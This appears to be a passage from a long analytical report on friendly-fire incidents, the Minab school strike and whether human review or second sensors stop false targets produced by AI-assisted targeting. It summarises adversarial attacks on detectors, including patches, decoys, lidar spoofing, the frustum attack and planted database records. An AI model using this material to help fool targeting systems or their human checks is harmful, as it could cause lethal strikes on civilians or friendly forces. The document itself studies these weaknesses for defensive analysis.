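The Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that a legal officer elsewhere in the group noticed friendly markings on a track that others had identified as an anti-ship missile. Someone then said over the radio, "Stop shooting at us." Investigators found that the cruiser's crew had ignored or failed to hear calls to cease fire.

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) attributes the incident partly to a lack of joint training, the cruiser crew's reluctance to challenge mistakes, and poor cohesion across the group. The cruiser, the Gettysburg, had operated with the group on only seven of the previous 45 days. Breaking Defense reports that investigators also criticised the crew for relying too heavily on the ship's technology. They placed most of the blame on the commanding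 officer, whose decision to fire they judged wrong given all the information available to him.

This was a plain error during a real Houthi attack. The attack contributed to it, but no published account suggests that the Houthis imitated a friendly aircraft, interfered with the ship's IFF or intended the Americans to shoot at each other.

### Kuwait and the Strait of Hormuz, 2026

Early on 2 March 2026, the third day of the US war with Iran, Kuwaiti forces shot down three US F-15E fighters. All six crew members survived. US Central Command (CENTCOM) runs American operations in the Middle East, and its *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) says that Kuwaiti air defences hit the jets by mistake during attacks by Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones. Later reports suggested that another fighter shot them down, rather than a ground-based missile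 as the phrase "air defences" had implied.

A single Kuwaiti F/A-18 fired three missiles and hit all three jets while Iranian drones were entering Kuwait, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by the defence news site TWZ (Rogoway, 2026). The damage and the crews' survival fit that account, since a fighter's heat-seeking missile carries a smaller warhead than most ground-launched missiles.

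The short range makes the mistake harder to explain. *Kuwaiti F/A-18's Triple Friendly Fire Shootdown Gets Stranger By The Day* (Newdick, 2026) describes an apparently genuine video in which the F/A-18 and an F-15E appear close together in a clear sky. A former F/A-18 pilot told Newdick that ground controllers might have directed the Kuwaiti pilot to the wrong aircraft, and the Kuwaiti pilot might then have "seen what he wanted to see". The former pilot found even this barely plausible, and thought an accidental launch could explain one loss but not three.

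Air & Space Forces Magazine could not establish whether the American jets had their IFF switched on (*Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s*). Another former fighter pilot told the magazine that getting no IFF reply would not have justified firing, and that the Kuwaiti pilot should then have identified the aircraft by eye. Kuwait's fighters carry equipment that sends and answers IFF signals, according to Sandboxx's *American F-15 pilot was shot down twice during Operation Epic Fury*.

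Kuwaiti forces were under unusual strain. An Iranian drone had killed six US soldiers in Kuwait the day before, and Sandboxx reports that Kuwait intercepted 394 Shahed-type drones in about the first week of the war. The Washington Examiner's *F-15 pilot shot down over Iran was downed in Kuwait month prior* reports that Kuwait accepted responsibility and that both countries opened investigations. None of these accounts gives an official cause or mentions Iranian deception.

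A US F-16 went down on 4 December 2026 near the Strait of Hormuz, where Iran had been launching drones and missiles at ships and US forces. Two days later, CENTCOM preliminarily attributed the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another US aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). A full investigation is still under way.

"Incorrect targeting" is the Pentagon's new name for what it used to call friendly fire. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, quotes its chief spokesman announcing the change on the same day as CENTCOM's statement. It is unclear from the phrase whether a person, a sensor or a computer made the error. A US official confirmed to Toropin that American forces had fired on the F-16, but Slayton (2026), in *F-16 that crashed in Strait of Hormuz went down after ‘incorrect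 targeting’*, notes that they may not have hit it directly.

*US F-16 That Crashed Near Iran Likely Taken Down by Friendly Fire* (DeCamp, 2026) summarises the leading theory, which comes from the New York Times. A second F-16 may have been aiming at an Iranian cruise missile, and its pilot may not have realised that the weapon had locked onto the first F-16. In that case, the intended target was real and the weapon followed the wrong object.

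Iran's military spokesman blamed "a serious operational error and misidentification" by tired American forces, which also suggests there was no deception. If Iran had tricked one US fighter into shooting down another, it would have had a reason to boast, although it might also have kept a successful method secret. Other Iranian statements conflicted with the spokesman's, so Iran's statements are weak evidence either way.

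### Conditions an enemy could create

The same circumstances recur in several of these losses.

| Friendly aircraft lost | Enemy attack | Identification | Contact with other units | Published accounts that blame enemy deception |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado, 2003 | Expected | No IFF reply, Mode 1 codes missing | Battery working alone | None |
| F/A-18, 2003 | Expected | Two batteries took the jet for a missile | Possible electronic interference | None |
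| F/A-18, 2024 | Under way | IFF faulty | Data link failing | None |
| Three F-15Es, 2026 | Under way | IFF status unknown | Not published | None |
| F-16, 2026 | Earlier the same day, possibly continuing | Not published | Not published | None |

An enemy can create the first condition simply by attacking. Suppose a fast object is heading for a ship and nobody can identify it. Let *p* be the chance that it is an enemy missile, *S* the loss if a missile hits the ship, and *F* the loss if the crew shoots down a friendly aircraft. If every shot works and every missile that the crew ignores hits the ship, firing is the less costly choice on average when

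p > F / (F + S)

If the captain considers losing the ship 20 times as bad as losing a jet, the crew should fire at an object that could be either a missile or a friendly jet when the chance that it is a missile exceeds 1/21, or about 5%. On a quiet day perhaps one such object in 100 is a missile, so the crew should hold fire. During a raid it might be one in four, so the crew should fire, even though three out of four of these shots would hit a friendly aircraft. An enemy can therefore make firing reasonable by launching a raid, without imitating anything. The danger is greater if the raid comes when the other side's jets are returning to land, as the Houthis' reply happened to in December 2024.

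An enemy can also create time pressure with fast or low-flying weapons that appear late on radar. In the real cases, the time available varied and was sometimes longer than a split second, though extra time helps only if somebody uses it to check the target. The Patriot battery had three minutes, and over Kuwait one aircraft apparently fired three separate missiles.

Jamming can interrupt both IFF and the links between units. In the earlier example of jammed IFF, a silent aircraft had a 9% chance of being an enemy, which was above the captain's 5% threshold. A crew that applied the threshold would fire at all 55 silent aircraft, 50 of them friendly. The Gettysburg's faulty equipment similarly limited what its crew could see, although the faults were the Navy's own.

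In December 1944, Germany sent English-speaking soldiers in American uniforms behind US lines in an operation called Greif. They failed to capture the bridges they were sent to take, but news of their presence made US troops suspicious of one another, and nervous soldiers shot at their own side. This is the closest historical match for deception that led to fratricide, although fratricide was not the Germans' main aim. Fear of disguised enemies was enough to cause it, without a false target in any particular place.

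An enemy has much less control over the other causes. It could not have omitted the Mode 1 codes from the Patriot battery, kept the Gettysburg away from its group for 38 of 45 days, or introduced the software fault in the ships' IFF. But it could learn about such weaknesses and wait for them. Removing them would help against both deception and ordinary error.

Mistakes of this kind also happen without a raid. Newdick recalls that in 1994 two US F-15s shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing 26 people, after the pilots had identified them by eye. *Iran war* (Abraham, 2026) describes how an Iranian warship hit one of its own navy's support vessels during a 2020 exercise, killing 19 sailors. Militaries make these errors on their own often enough that a new one is, by itself, poor evidence of an enemy trick.

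### Adversarial inputs

There is no publicly confirmed case of a military strike caused by an adversarial input, such as a printed pattern, a crafted radar signal or poisoned training data that made a detector label a bus, a field or a friendly tank as a target. The confirmed deceptions in war used decoys, disguises and false reports, which could also fool people.

As with the Russian mannequins, proof would require the detector's record of the wrong label, evidence that the label led to the strike, and the object or signal that caused it. Without that object or signal, the false label would look like an ordinary detector mistake.

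Armed forces hold most of these records and are slow to publish them. The Navy took almost a year to release its Gettysburg investigation and removed the names of those responsible. The report on White's death took even longer. Neither case involved an enemy defeating a secret targeting model, which a government would have more reason to conceal. A successful attack could therefore have happened without becoming public, but the experiments with patches and false lidar points are not evidence that one has.

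## Do human reviewers catch false targets?

A person who looks at the MIT turtle sees a turtle, even when the classifier labels it a rifle. Many governments and critics of autonomous weapons rely on this difference when they insist that a person approve each strike. Reviewers should therefore stop some false targets, but they may see only a symbol on a map, have no time to look, or face a decoy that would fool a person too.

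### The case for a human check

Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini (2022), in *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich*, make this argument about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a person's approval. Their title refers to an experiment in which a model labelled slightly altered pictures of school buses as ostriches. A human operator would never make that mistake, they write, so a person with real control over the weapon could prevent the strike. They call this person a "fail-safe", an engineering term for something that keeps a machine safe when another part fails. They also argue that no software fix can remove the weakness, because it comes from the way deep-learning models work, so a person has to catch the errors.

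This argument works only if the person and the model make different mistakes. Suppose a detector raises 40 alarms, ten for real launchers and 30 for false targets, and a reviewer approves nine of the ten launchers. The reviewer might approve 5% of the false targets if they are buses with patches on their roofs, but 90% if they are realistic inflatable launchers.

| Case | Real launchers approved | False targets approved (average) | Share of approved targets that are real |
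|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 30 | 25% |
| Review of patched buses | 9 | 1.5 | 86% |
| Review of good decoys | 9 | 27 | 25% |

Human review removes nearly all the false targets created by the patches. It doesn't help against the decoys, because the reviewer rejects real and false launchers at the same rate. Many false targets probably fall between these two cases, like the DiffSign traffic signs, which fooled some people but far fewer than the older fakes did.

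Amoroso and colleagues want "meaningful human control", a phrase from the diplomatic talks on autonomous weapons. In their view, operators have this control only if they understand what data the machine is using and why it recommends a target.

### What a reviewer needs

A reviewer can catch a false target only if the screen shows enough to identify the object. A radar track provides no picture to compare with the label, and the Patriot crew that shot down a Tornado jet in 2003 saw the aircraft as a symbol. Camera images can also contain too little detail. If each pixel of a satellite picture covers half a metre, a 12-metre bus is 24 pixels long and five wide. A reviewer could see that it was a long vehicle but might not be able to rule out a missile launcher.

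Some software highlights the part of an image that led to a label, so that a reviewer can judge whether the label makes sense. Adversaries can attack these explanations too. Amoroso and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered a picture of a truck. The model still labelled it correctly, but the software highlighted the cloudy sky behind the truck as the reason. That would make a reviewer suspicious, whereas an adversary would want a plausible explanation for a false label, which this experiment did not produce. The result is still a good reason to show reviewers the original image alongside the explanation.

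The time available to check each target depends on the number of reviewers as well as the speed of the war. The first day's rate in Iran, more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, is about one every 86 seconds. Each check could have taken longer, because many people can work at once and can check fixed sites days ahead. At half an hour each, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours of work, or one eight-hour shift for 63 people. If a force selects targets faster without adding reviewers, they have less time for each check. In *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026), Steven Feldstein, a former US deputy assistant secretary of state, says that operators' time to review intelligence is "exceedingly small" and that mistakes will follow.

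People under pressure can also misread a correct display. In 1988 the crew of the US cruiser Vincennes, which had no AI, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed 290 people. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's recordings showed that it was climbing.

Reviewers also need information from outside the file they are checking. If the software assembles a picture, a label and a summary from one database, a reviewer who compares them will find that they agree. In Azizabad, only someone who knew about the memorial ceremony could have explained why so many people had gathered.

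Finally, reviewers must be free to refuse a target because of doubt alone. Investigators of the Gettysburg incident partly blamed the crew's reluctance to challenge mistakes. Incentives can also discourage refusal. A reviewer who rejects a real launcher may find out when it fires, while one who approves a false target may never find out. Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk lies in whether anyone checks the answer afterwards, not in whether a person or a machine decides.

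### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output with too little checking. It can lead people to act on a wrong recommendation, or to overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to judge whether military aircraft were friendly or hostile. Participants could change their answers after seeing advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most likely to trust it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. A short introduction to AI might therefore make a cautious reviewer too trusting, but the experiment compared people who already differed in knowledge and did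 not train anyone.

*Overtrust in AI recommendations about whether or not to kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments in which volunteers saw a rapid series of aerial pictures, each with a symbol marking it as an enemy or a civilian site. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and the volunteer had to decide what it showed and whether to fire. A robot then gave a randomly chosen opinion. When the robot disagreed, volunteers reversed their judgement in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

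Holbrook's volunteers had to rely on memory because the symbols had disappeared and looking at the picture again would not show them. A reviewer who can study a turtle for as long as needed is in a much better position. The experiment is closer to a strike based on a brief, blurred detection, where the reviewer has little evidence to weigh against the machine's advice.

Experts make such errors even when contrary evidence is in front of them. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier and colleagues put airline pilots in a flight simulator and sent them a false warning of an engine fire while the other engine instruments stayed normal. All 21 pilots who received the warning shut down the engine, and 14 later remembered at least one other sign of fire that never appeared. Pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation were more likely to check it and made fewer errors. Later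 work by some of the same researchers found that two-person crews made about as many of these errors as people working alone, so a second reviewer with the same screen may add little.

Reviewers may also miss false targets because they are rare. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe and two colleagues asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in 100 did. If target reviewers respond the same way, an adversary who uses a trick rarely could have a better chance of success each time than one who uses it constantly.

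People sometimes trust machines too little. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues (2002) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain, with help from an automated aid. Most students preferred to be judged on their own answers, even after learning that the aid made about half as many mistakes as they did. A reviewer who distrusted a targeting system in this way would stop more false targets but also reject more real ones.

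These experiments used students, members of the public and airline pilots. None tested professional targeting staff against false targets that an enemy had built, so the percentages cannot predict how often a military reviewer would fail. The experiments do show that human approval is a weak safeguard if the reviewer has little to check the output against.

### The school in Minab

The best-documented failure of review in a war fought with AI targeting software came on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli campaign against Iran, when missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian deaths, counts at least 157 people killed, most of them children.

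A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded that the United States had carried out the attack. The mission found that the attackers had aimed at the school itself rather than at another target, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes in strikes on Minab* (2026). After the first missile struck the lower part of the school, children moved to the upper floor, which a second missile then hit. Washington has not formally accepted responsibility, although the head of CENTCOM told Congress that the attack "correlated" with a US strike, according to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026).

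The available accounts describe an error, and none suggests that anyone deceived the Americans. The building had once been part of a neighbouring naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. By 2016 a wall separated it from the base and it had become a school, according to the Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US’ strike on the Minab school in Iran*. US records still listed it as a military site. Human Rights Watch (2026) cites a report that CENTCOM officers created the strike coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's main intelligence service.

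The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times investigation, reports that one analyst noticed the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019. The tool wasn't linked to the official target database, MIDB, so the note never reached the commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating its entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual input, and its automated replacement is years behind schedule. The New York Times (2026) adds that Iran's navy had not been a top priority for the DIA, which focused on Iran's missiles and on China and North Korea.

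A current picture could have exposed the mistake. The Asser Institute describes recent satellite images showing painted walls, play areas and sports fields. The Decoder, citing the New York Times, reports that the imagery the military used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, after the wall had gone up, and even the old picture probably showed some sign of the change. But a wall does not look suspicious unless a reviewer knows that it is new. Albergotti (2026) similarly argues in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that reviewers who did not compare recent images with older ones had little reason to doubt the record. The school also appeared in Iranian business listings, so an internet search could have given reviewers the independent information they lacked.

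According to Albergotti, a fixed site such as this normally goes on a list that CENTCOM maintains over many years and military lawyers examine. Human reviewers look at the site again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software to compare satellite images for changes, but Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had done so. The Decoder describes another, optional check called target vetting, in which staff test the intelligence behind a target. It is also unclear whether CENTCOM used this check for Minab.

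Speed may well have made the checks worse, but no published record shows how long anyone spent on the school. A site that had been in the database for years did not need a decision within seconds, though reviewers had to refresh a very large list at once. Reports describe 1,000 targets in a day, and CSIS estimates that the first day's total was ten times what US forces could have managed before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) puts the overall total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

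The Pentagon had also cut its teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%, according to the Ukrainian news site Focus, which summarised an investigation that Bloomberg published in September. CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from it checked the site before the strike.

According to Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), the UN mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not sufficiently verified it. This could still fit the explanation that the record was old, since a report about a commander might have raised the priority of a site already on the list. Reviewers would then have had to check both what the building was and who was inside it, and an up-to-date picture would have shown only what the building was.

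### The dispute over Maven

In the first detailed account, Albergotti's sources said in March that human analysts had missed both the changes in the satellite images and the public information about the school. They said the military mostly used AI to find unknown or moving targets, not fixed sites it had already identified, and that AI would probably not have made this mistake.

Bloomberg's September investigation, which cited Pentagon officials familiar with the internal inquiry, attributed a larger role in the strike to Maven. According to Focus's summary, some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to detect outdated or contradictory intelligence automatically because it combines data from more than 150 sources. Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it was not responsible for the source data or for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software had caused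 the strike.

EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg finding that Maven recommended the school as a target. Pentagon officials maintain that Maven does not independently select targets. Part of this disagreement may be over what counts as a recommendation. Maven could have moved an existing entry up a list, which some people would call a recommendation, without having examined a picture of the school and labelled it a military building. No published account shows that a detector made that labelling error.

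The March and September accounts can both be right. People created the false information by failing to update the record, and others may then have checked it less carefully because they trusted the software to find problems. That would be the less visible form of automation bias, in which staff take the absence of a warning as evidence that nothing is wrong.

Only the military's records can show whether this happened. In May, Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) quoted the head of CENTCOM saying the inquiry was "coming to an end". According to Egypt Independent, members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version in April and that CENTCOM has held it since. O'Connor reported on 26 November that the Pentagon had still not released the findings.

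### What a planted record would have met

Nobody planted the entry for the school, but the checks it passed give some idea of how a deliberate falsehood would have fared.

| Check | What happened at Minab | What a planted record would have met |
|---|---|---|
| Creating the entry | The entry was once true | Access controls, or staff who judge the source |
| Later reviews of the site | Staff left the entry unchanged | The same habit of accepting existing entries |
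| The analyst's note | It stayed in an unconnected tool | A correction could get lost in the same way |
| Legal review | Lawyers apparently did not know it was a school | Lawyers who apply the law to the facts they receive |
| Check in the last 24 to 48 hours | Reviewers had little reason to doubt the record | A comparison of images that shows no change, if the site had not changed |
| Maven | Some staff expected a warning | A warning only if other data contradicted the record |
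| Civilian-harm team | Nobody checked the site | A person looking for signs of civilian use |

Creating the entry would be the hardest part. An outsider would have to get into a protected military database or deceive the people who write its entries. Such deception has happened in other settings, if the Afghan accounts of false tips are right. Minab doesn't show how well the database resists intrusion, because the people who made the entry were authorized to do so.

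Once a false record was in the database, it would have benefited from the trust that staff place in existing entries. The entry for the school remained wrong for about ten years, and the building stayed on the list even though one analyst spotted the change and staff reviewed the building repeatedly. That error survived without anyone trying to protect it, so a false record designed to look convincing would probably have lasted at least as long.

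Reviewers can catch false records more easily when there is more public information about a place. If a school is recorded as a barracks, its pupils, playground or public listing can reveal the error. A private house or warehouse has fewer such signs, and it is hard to tell from above who uses it. A reviewer could study a clear, recent picture of such a building and find no reason to reject a false record.

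### How the military changed Maven

The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, a summary of Bloomberg's coverage, reports that CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the system after the strike. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building has a military or civilian use. The military has also added more public information about civilian activity around targets and tightened the rules for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

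These changes directly address the failure at Minab. They would also help against a planted record that listed a known school as a barracks, because the public information would contradict it. A check for old data would not catch a newly planted record. Maven also cannot correct the military's official databases, so if an analyst rejects a bad entry and nobody fixes the original, another analyst may come across it later.

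Better warnings can make reviewers less careful, and this matters more against an enemy than against ordinary error. Suppose reviewers working alone catch 60% of bad records, so 40% get through. A new tool catches 80% of outdated records but only 30% of planted ones, whose authors have tried to avoid contradictions. If reviewers go on checking as before, and their errors are independent of the tool's, the share that gets through is

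(1 − *t*) × (1 − *h*)

where *t* is the share the tool catches and *h* is the share the reviewers catch. That gives 8% of outdated records and 28% of planted ones. If the reviewers stop checking and rely on the tool, 20% of outdated records get through, which is still half the original figure. But 70% of planted records do, far more than before the tool arrived.

The numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a force should test its reviewers and software together. A tool that performs well on accidental errors could increase the danger from errors an attacker causes if reviewers rely on it instead of checking targets themselves.

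### Maven's accuracy and the analysts'

People often argue for human review by citing figures that Bloomberg published in 2024 from Pentagon data. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) repeats them. Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts, and its accuracy fell below 30% in bad weather or poor visibility.

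Computer vision has improved greatly since those tests, and the Pentagon has changed Maven repeatedly, so the figures should not be used to judge what the system can do now. The tests also did not measure deception. An analyst who confuses two similar tanks in 16% of ordinary pictures may still recognise every patched bus, while a model that beats the analyst on tanks may still be fooled by the patch. Nor does an accuracy of 84% show how many of the errors were false targets and how many were missed ones.

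Field results are better evidence of whether the whole process protects civilians, but they are hard to interpret. Shabibi analysed early US use of Maven in Somalia and found no evidence that it had reduced civilian harm, which increased over the period. Maven may not have caused the increase, because the number of strikes and the rules for approving them also affect how many civilians die.

### Patches, decoys and false records

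Human review should work best against attacks that make an AI misidentify a bus but leave it looking like a bus to a person. These include written instructions that confuse a vision-language model, faint changes to an image file, and brightly coloured patches on the bus, which may even attract the reviewer's attention. A reviewer with a clear, current picture, a minute to look at it and the authority to reject the target should catch most of these attacks. Reviewers can't be expected to do so if the bus covers only a few pixels or the screen shows only a symbol.

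A good decoy is hard for a reviewer to catch because it imitates what the reviewer is looking for. Someone may notice that an inflatable launcher has left no tracks or has not moved for a week, but this takes time and evidence beyond a clear picture. Ghost aircraft on radar and missing IFF replies are even harder to catch because the operator has nothing to recognise by eye. Other sensors may help with both.

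Examining a target more closely helps least when its record is false, because the building in the image is real and only the description is wrong. To catch the error, someone has to know what the building is used for and tell a person who can stop the strike. In Minab, the analyst knew the building's use seven years before the missile strike.

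## Does checking with a second sensor or source stop false targets?

In Minab, reviewers repeatedly checked the same record and reached the same answer. Comparing different kinds of evidence, such as a radar track and a photograph, is a stronger check. It removes most accidental errors because two different types of sensor seldom make the same mistake about the same object. It works much less well when an adversary has prepared the object to deceive both.

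### How cross-cueing works

Cross-cueing means using one sensor's detection to point another sensor at the same place for confirmation. A radar that watches a whole province might pick up a large metal object on a farm road. The echo doesn't show what the object is, so software sends the coordinates to a drone, which turns its camera towards the road. The alarm goes to a reviewer as confirmed if the camera's detector reports a rocket launcher, but operators drop the alarm if the camera shows a combine harvester.

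Let *A* be the event that the first sensor wrongly flags a harmless object, and *B* the event that the second sensor wrongly confirms it. If the two errors are independent, then

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B)

If the first sensor flags one harmless object in 1,000 and the second confirms one in 20, both go wrong for only one object in 20,000. The rule that holds in every case is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

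where P(B | A) is the chance that the second sensor errs when the first already has. Even ordinary errors are rarely quite independent. If the pipes on the farmer's truck are metal, they may look like launch tubes to a camera and also return a strong radar echo.

An adversary can deliberately raise P(B | A) by giving the false target whatever the second sensor responds to. A printed patch on a bus roof has no effect on radar, so a radar check should expose it. An inflatable launcher with a heater and a radar reflector could pass both thermal and radar checks. The Czech company Inflatech sells inflatable copies of military vehicles that it says can deceive thermal cameras and radars as well as the eye.

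Armies fed matching false evidence to several enemy sources long before AI. In 1944 the Allies invented an army group in south-east England to make Germany expect the invasion near Calais. They moored dummy landing craft where German aircraft could photograph them, radio operators imitated the traffic of real divisions, and double agents reported matching troop movements. Few German aircraft got through to take pictures, so the agents' reports probably contributed most to the deception.

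### A worked example

Suppose an area holds 10,000 objects, of which 20 are targets. The first sensor finds 90% of the targets and wrongly flags 0.1% of everything else, which gives 18 true alarms and about 10 false ones. The adversary then plants 50 decoys. Each has a 60% chance of fooling the first sensor, so they add 30 false alarms on average. A second sensor confirms 90% of the true targets it checks and 5% of ordinary false alarms.

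| Situation | True targets | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sensor, no decoys | 18 | 10 | 64% |
| First sensor, with decoys | 18 | 40 | 31% |
| Both sensors, decoys pass the second 5% of the time | 16.2 | 2 | 89% |
| Both sensors, decoys pass the second 80% of the time | 16.2 | 24.5 | 40% |

If the decoys are no better than ordinary false alarms at passing the second sensor, the check almost undoes the adversary's work. If they pass it 80% of the time, most confirmed alarms are false. For a pass rate *q*, the share of confirmed alarms that are real is

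16.2 / (16.2 + 0.5 + 30q)

This falls below half once *q* exceeds about 52%, so the adversary doesn't need perfect decoys.

The confirmed list may also be more dangerous than the original one. A commander who knows the original list is 31% reliable would probably treat its alarms as leads that need more work. The same commander may order strikes from the confirmed list if they believe two sensors have made it 89% reliable, although the true figure is 40%.

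A third sensor that the decoys were not built to fool would raise the share again, to about 92% if it rejected decoys as often as the second sensor rejects ordinary false alarms. But every extra check also rejects some real targets. Of the original 20, the first sensor finds 18, about 16 pass the second check and between 14 and 15 pass the third. Requiring the sensors to agree also makes hiding easier, because an adversary then needs to hide a launcher from only one of them.

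### Attacks on cameras and lidar together

Most published attacks on combined sensors concern self-driving cars, which continuously merge camera and lidar data, a process called sensor fusion. Some systems use a separate model for each sensor to list objects, then match the lists using fixed rules. Others feed data from both sensors into one trained model. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, note that using one model may be more accurate, while fixed rules are easier to inspect and can include safety measures.

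Crude attacks on one sensor usually fail. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) added false lidar points to recordings of road traffic and left the camera images unchanged. Three of the four fusion models they tested this way generally accepted the false object in fewer than 5% of attempts. The fourth was much easier to fool, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

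The researchers then found a way to make the camera's images match a false target without tampering with the camera. A single camera shows an object's direction but not its distance, so a car it detects could be anywhere inside a pyramid that starts at the lens and widens with distance. The team placed false lidar points inside this pyramid, in front of or behind the real car, so that the image of the real car seemed to confirm the false one. They named this the frustum attack, after the geometric term for part of a pyramid. In one example, they scattered 20 points at random about 7 metres behind a car that had returned 238 points. The model reported a car at the false position and missed the real one.

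Researchers simulated more than 75 million such attacks on seven models, four of which combined camera and lidar. They used between 2 and 200 false points and placed them from 10 metres in front of the real car to 30 metres behind it. When the real car was 15 to 40 metres away, nearly 100% of cases were attackable on every model. A case counted as attackable if at least one of the many combinations of points and distance produced a false car, so this figure is not the success rate of individual attempts. An adversary on a real road would have to choose a combination without knowing which one would succeed.

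However, the attack needed no knowledge of the model, and when it was possible, the minimum number of points needed averaged under 20 for nearly all the models. Using a real laser and lidar, Hallyburton and colleagues moved a cluster of false points steadily towards and away from a real car. They did not fully demonstrate the attack with both the laser and the car moving.

The frustum attack also points to a weakness in military cross-cueing. A second sensor helps only if it measures the property in doubt. Suppose a false radio signal suggests that a launcher has entered a village, and a drone finds a large truck at the spot. The drone's camera has confirmed that a vehicle is there, but not that it is a launcher. In Ukraine, a radar and a microphone could both detect an approaching drone without showing whether it carried a warhead.

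Cao, Wang and colleagues deceived a camera and a lidar with a single object by changing its shape, which affects both the camera image and the lidar points. Stickers change how an object looks but barely affect lidar, and lasers that deceive lidar had no proven effect on the models that read camera images. Using stickers and lasers together would have required precise timing. The team had full knowledge of the models and started from roadside objects such as a traffic cone, which ended up looking slightly worn or broken.

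In simulations based on 100 real driving scenes for each of three types of object, the altered objects evaded detection more than 91% of the time. Objects designed to evade one fusion model also evaded others about 75% of the time. A 3D-printed version evaded detection by a vehicle-mounted lidar in 107 of 108 frames. In a miniature scene with both a camera and a lidar, the attack succeeded 85 to 90% of the time across 20 positions. A simulated car running the Apollo driving software hit an altered traffic cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

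These objects were hidden, so the experiment gives no success rate for false targets. It does show that an adversary who defeats one sensor can also defeat the other. Later researchers extended the idea to a third sensor. *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of attacks on lidar, describes passive objects that hid a vehicle from camera, lidar and radar together, with a high success rate on a real test car.

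For false objects, the closest newer result is Khan and Hasan's 85.5% success rate. Their attack was simulated, so they avoided the hard part, which is making two physical signals line up on a moving sensor. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on self-driving cars, proposes a way to do this as a direction for future research, with an infrared laser aimed at the camera and a second laser aimed at the lidar. The false signals would have to fall in the same place after the car's software had combined both views into one map, a step called fusion. The survey finds that attacks on fusion remain relatively little explored.

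Some defences against false objects can also help an adversary hide real ones. A defence called CARLO rejects a detected object if many lidar points appear to lie behind it, since a solid object should have blocked those pulses. Hallyburton and colleagues put false points behind real cars, which made CARLO reject the cars in more than 40% of cases at 50 metres. A military cross-check that automatically deleted suspicious targets could fail in the same way.

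### Several reports with one origin

The German officers who aimed the V-1s could compare reports from several agents in Britain, but MI5 controlled all of those agents, so asking one more would not have given the officers an independent check.

Suppose there is a 2% chance that a launcher is hidden in a certain warehouse, and that a report of one is four times as likely if it is there as if it is not. Three independent reports multiply the odds by 4 × 4 × 4, or 64, which raises the chance to about 57%. If two of the reports are copies of the third, the odds rise only fourfold and the chance is about 8%. An analyst who mistakes the copies for independent reports will think a launcher is about seven times as likely as it is.

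Several reports can seem to confirm each other when they all come from the same source, a problem intelligence analysts call circular reporting. Before the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US agencies received several reports that Iraq had tried to buy uranium from Niger. United Nations inspectors showed that documents describing the deal were forged, and the CIA later concluded that the earlier reports were based on the same forgeries. A forged report of a weapons store could spread in the same way, although the Niger case concerned a reason for war rather than a missile target.

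At Minab, each review began from the same outdated database entry, which was an honest mistake. The Decoder reports that at least two intelligence databases have never been connected to the official one, so reviewers could come across the old claim several times with little chance of seeing a correction.

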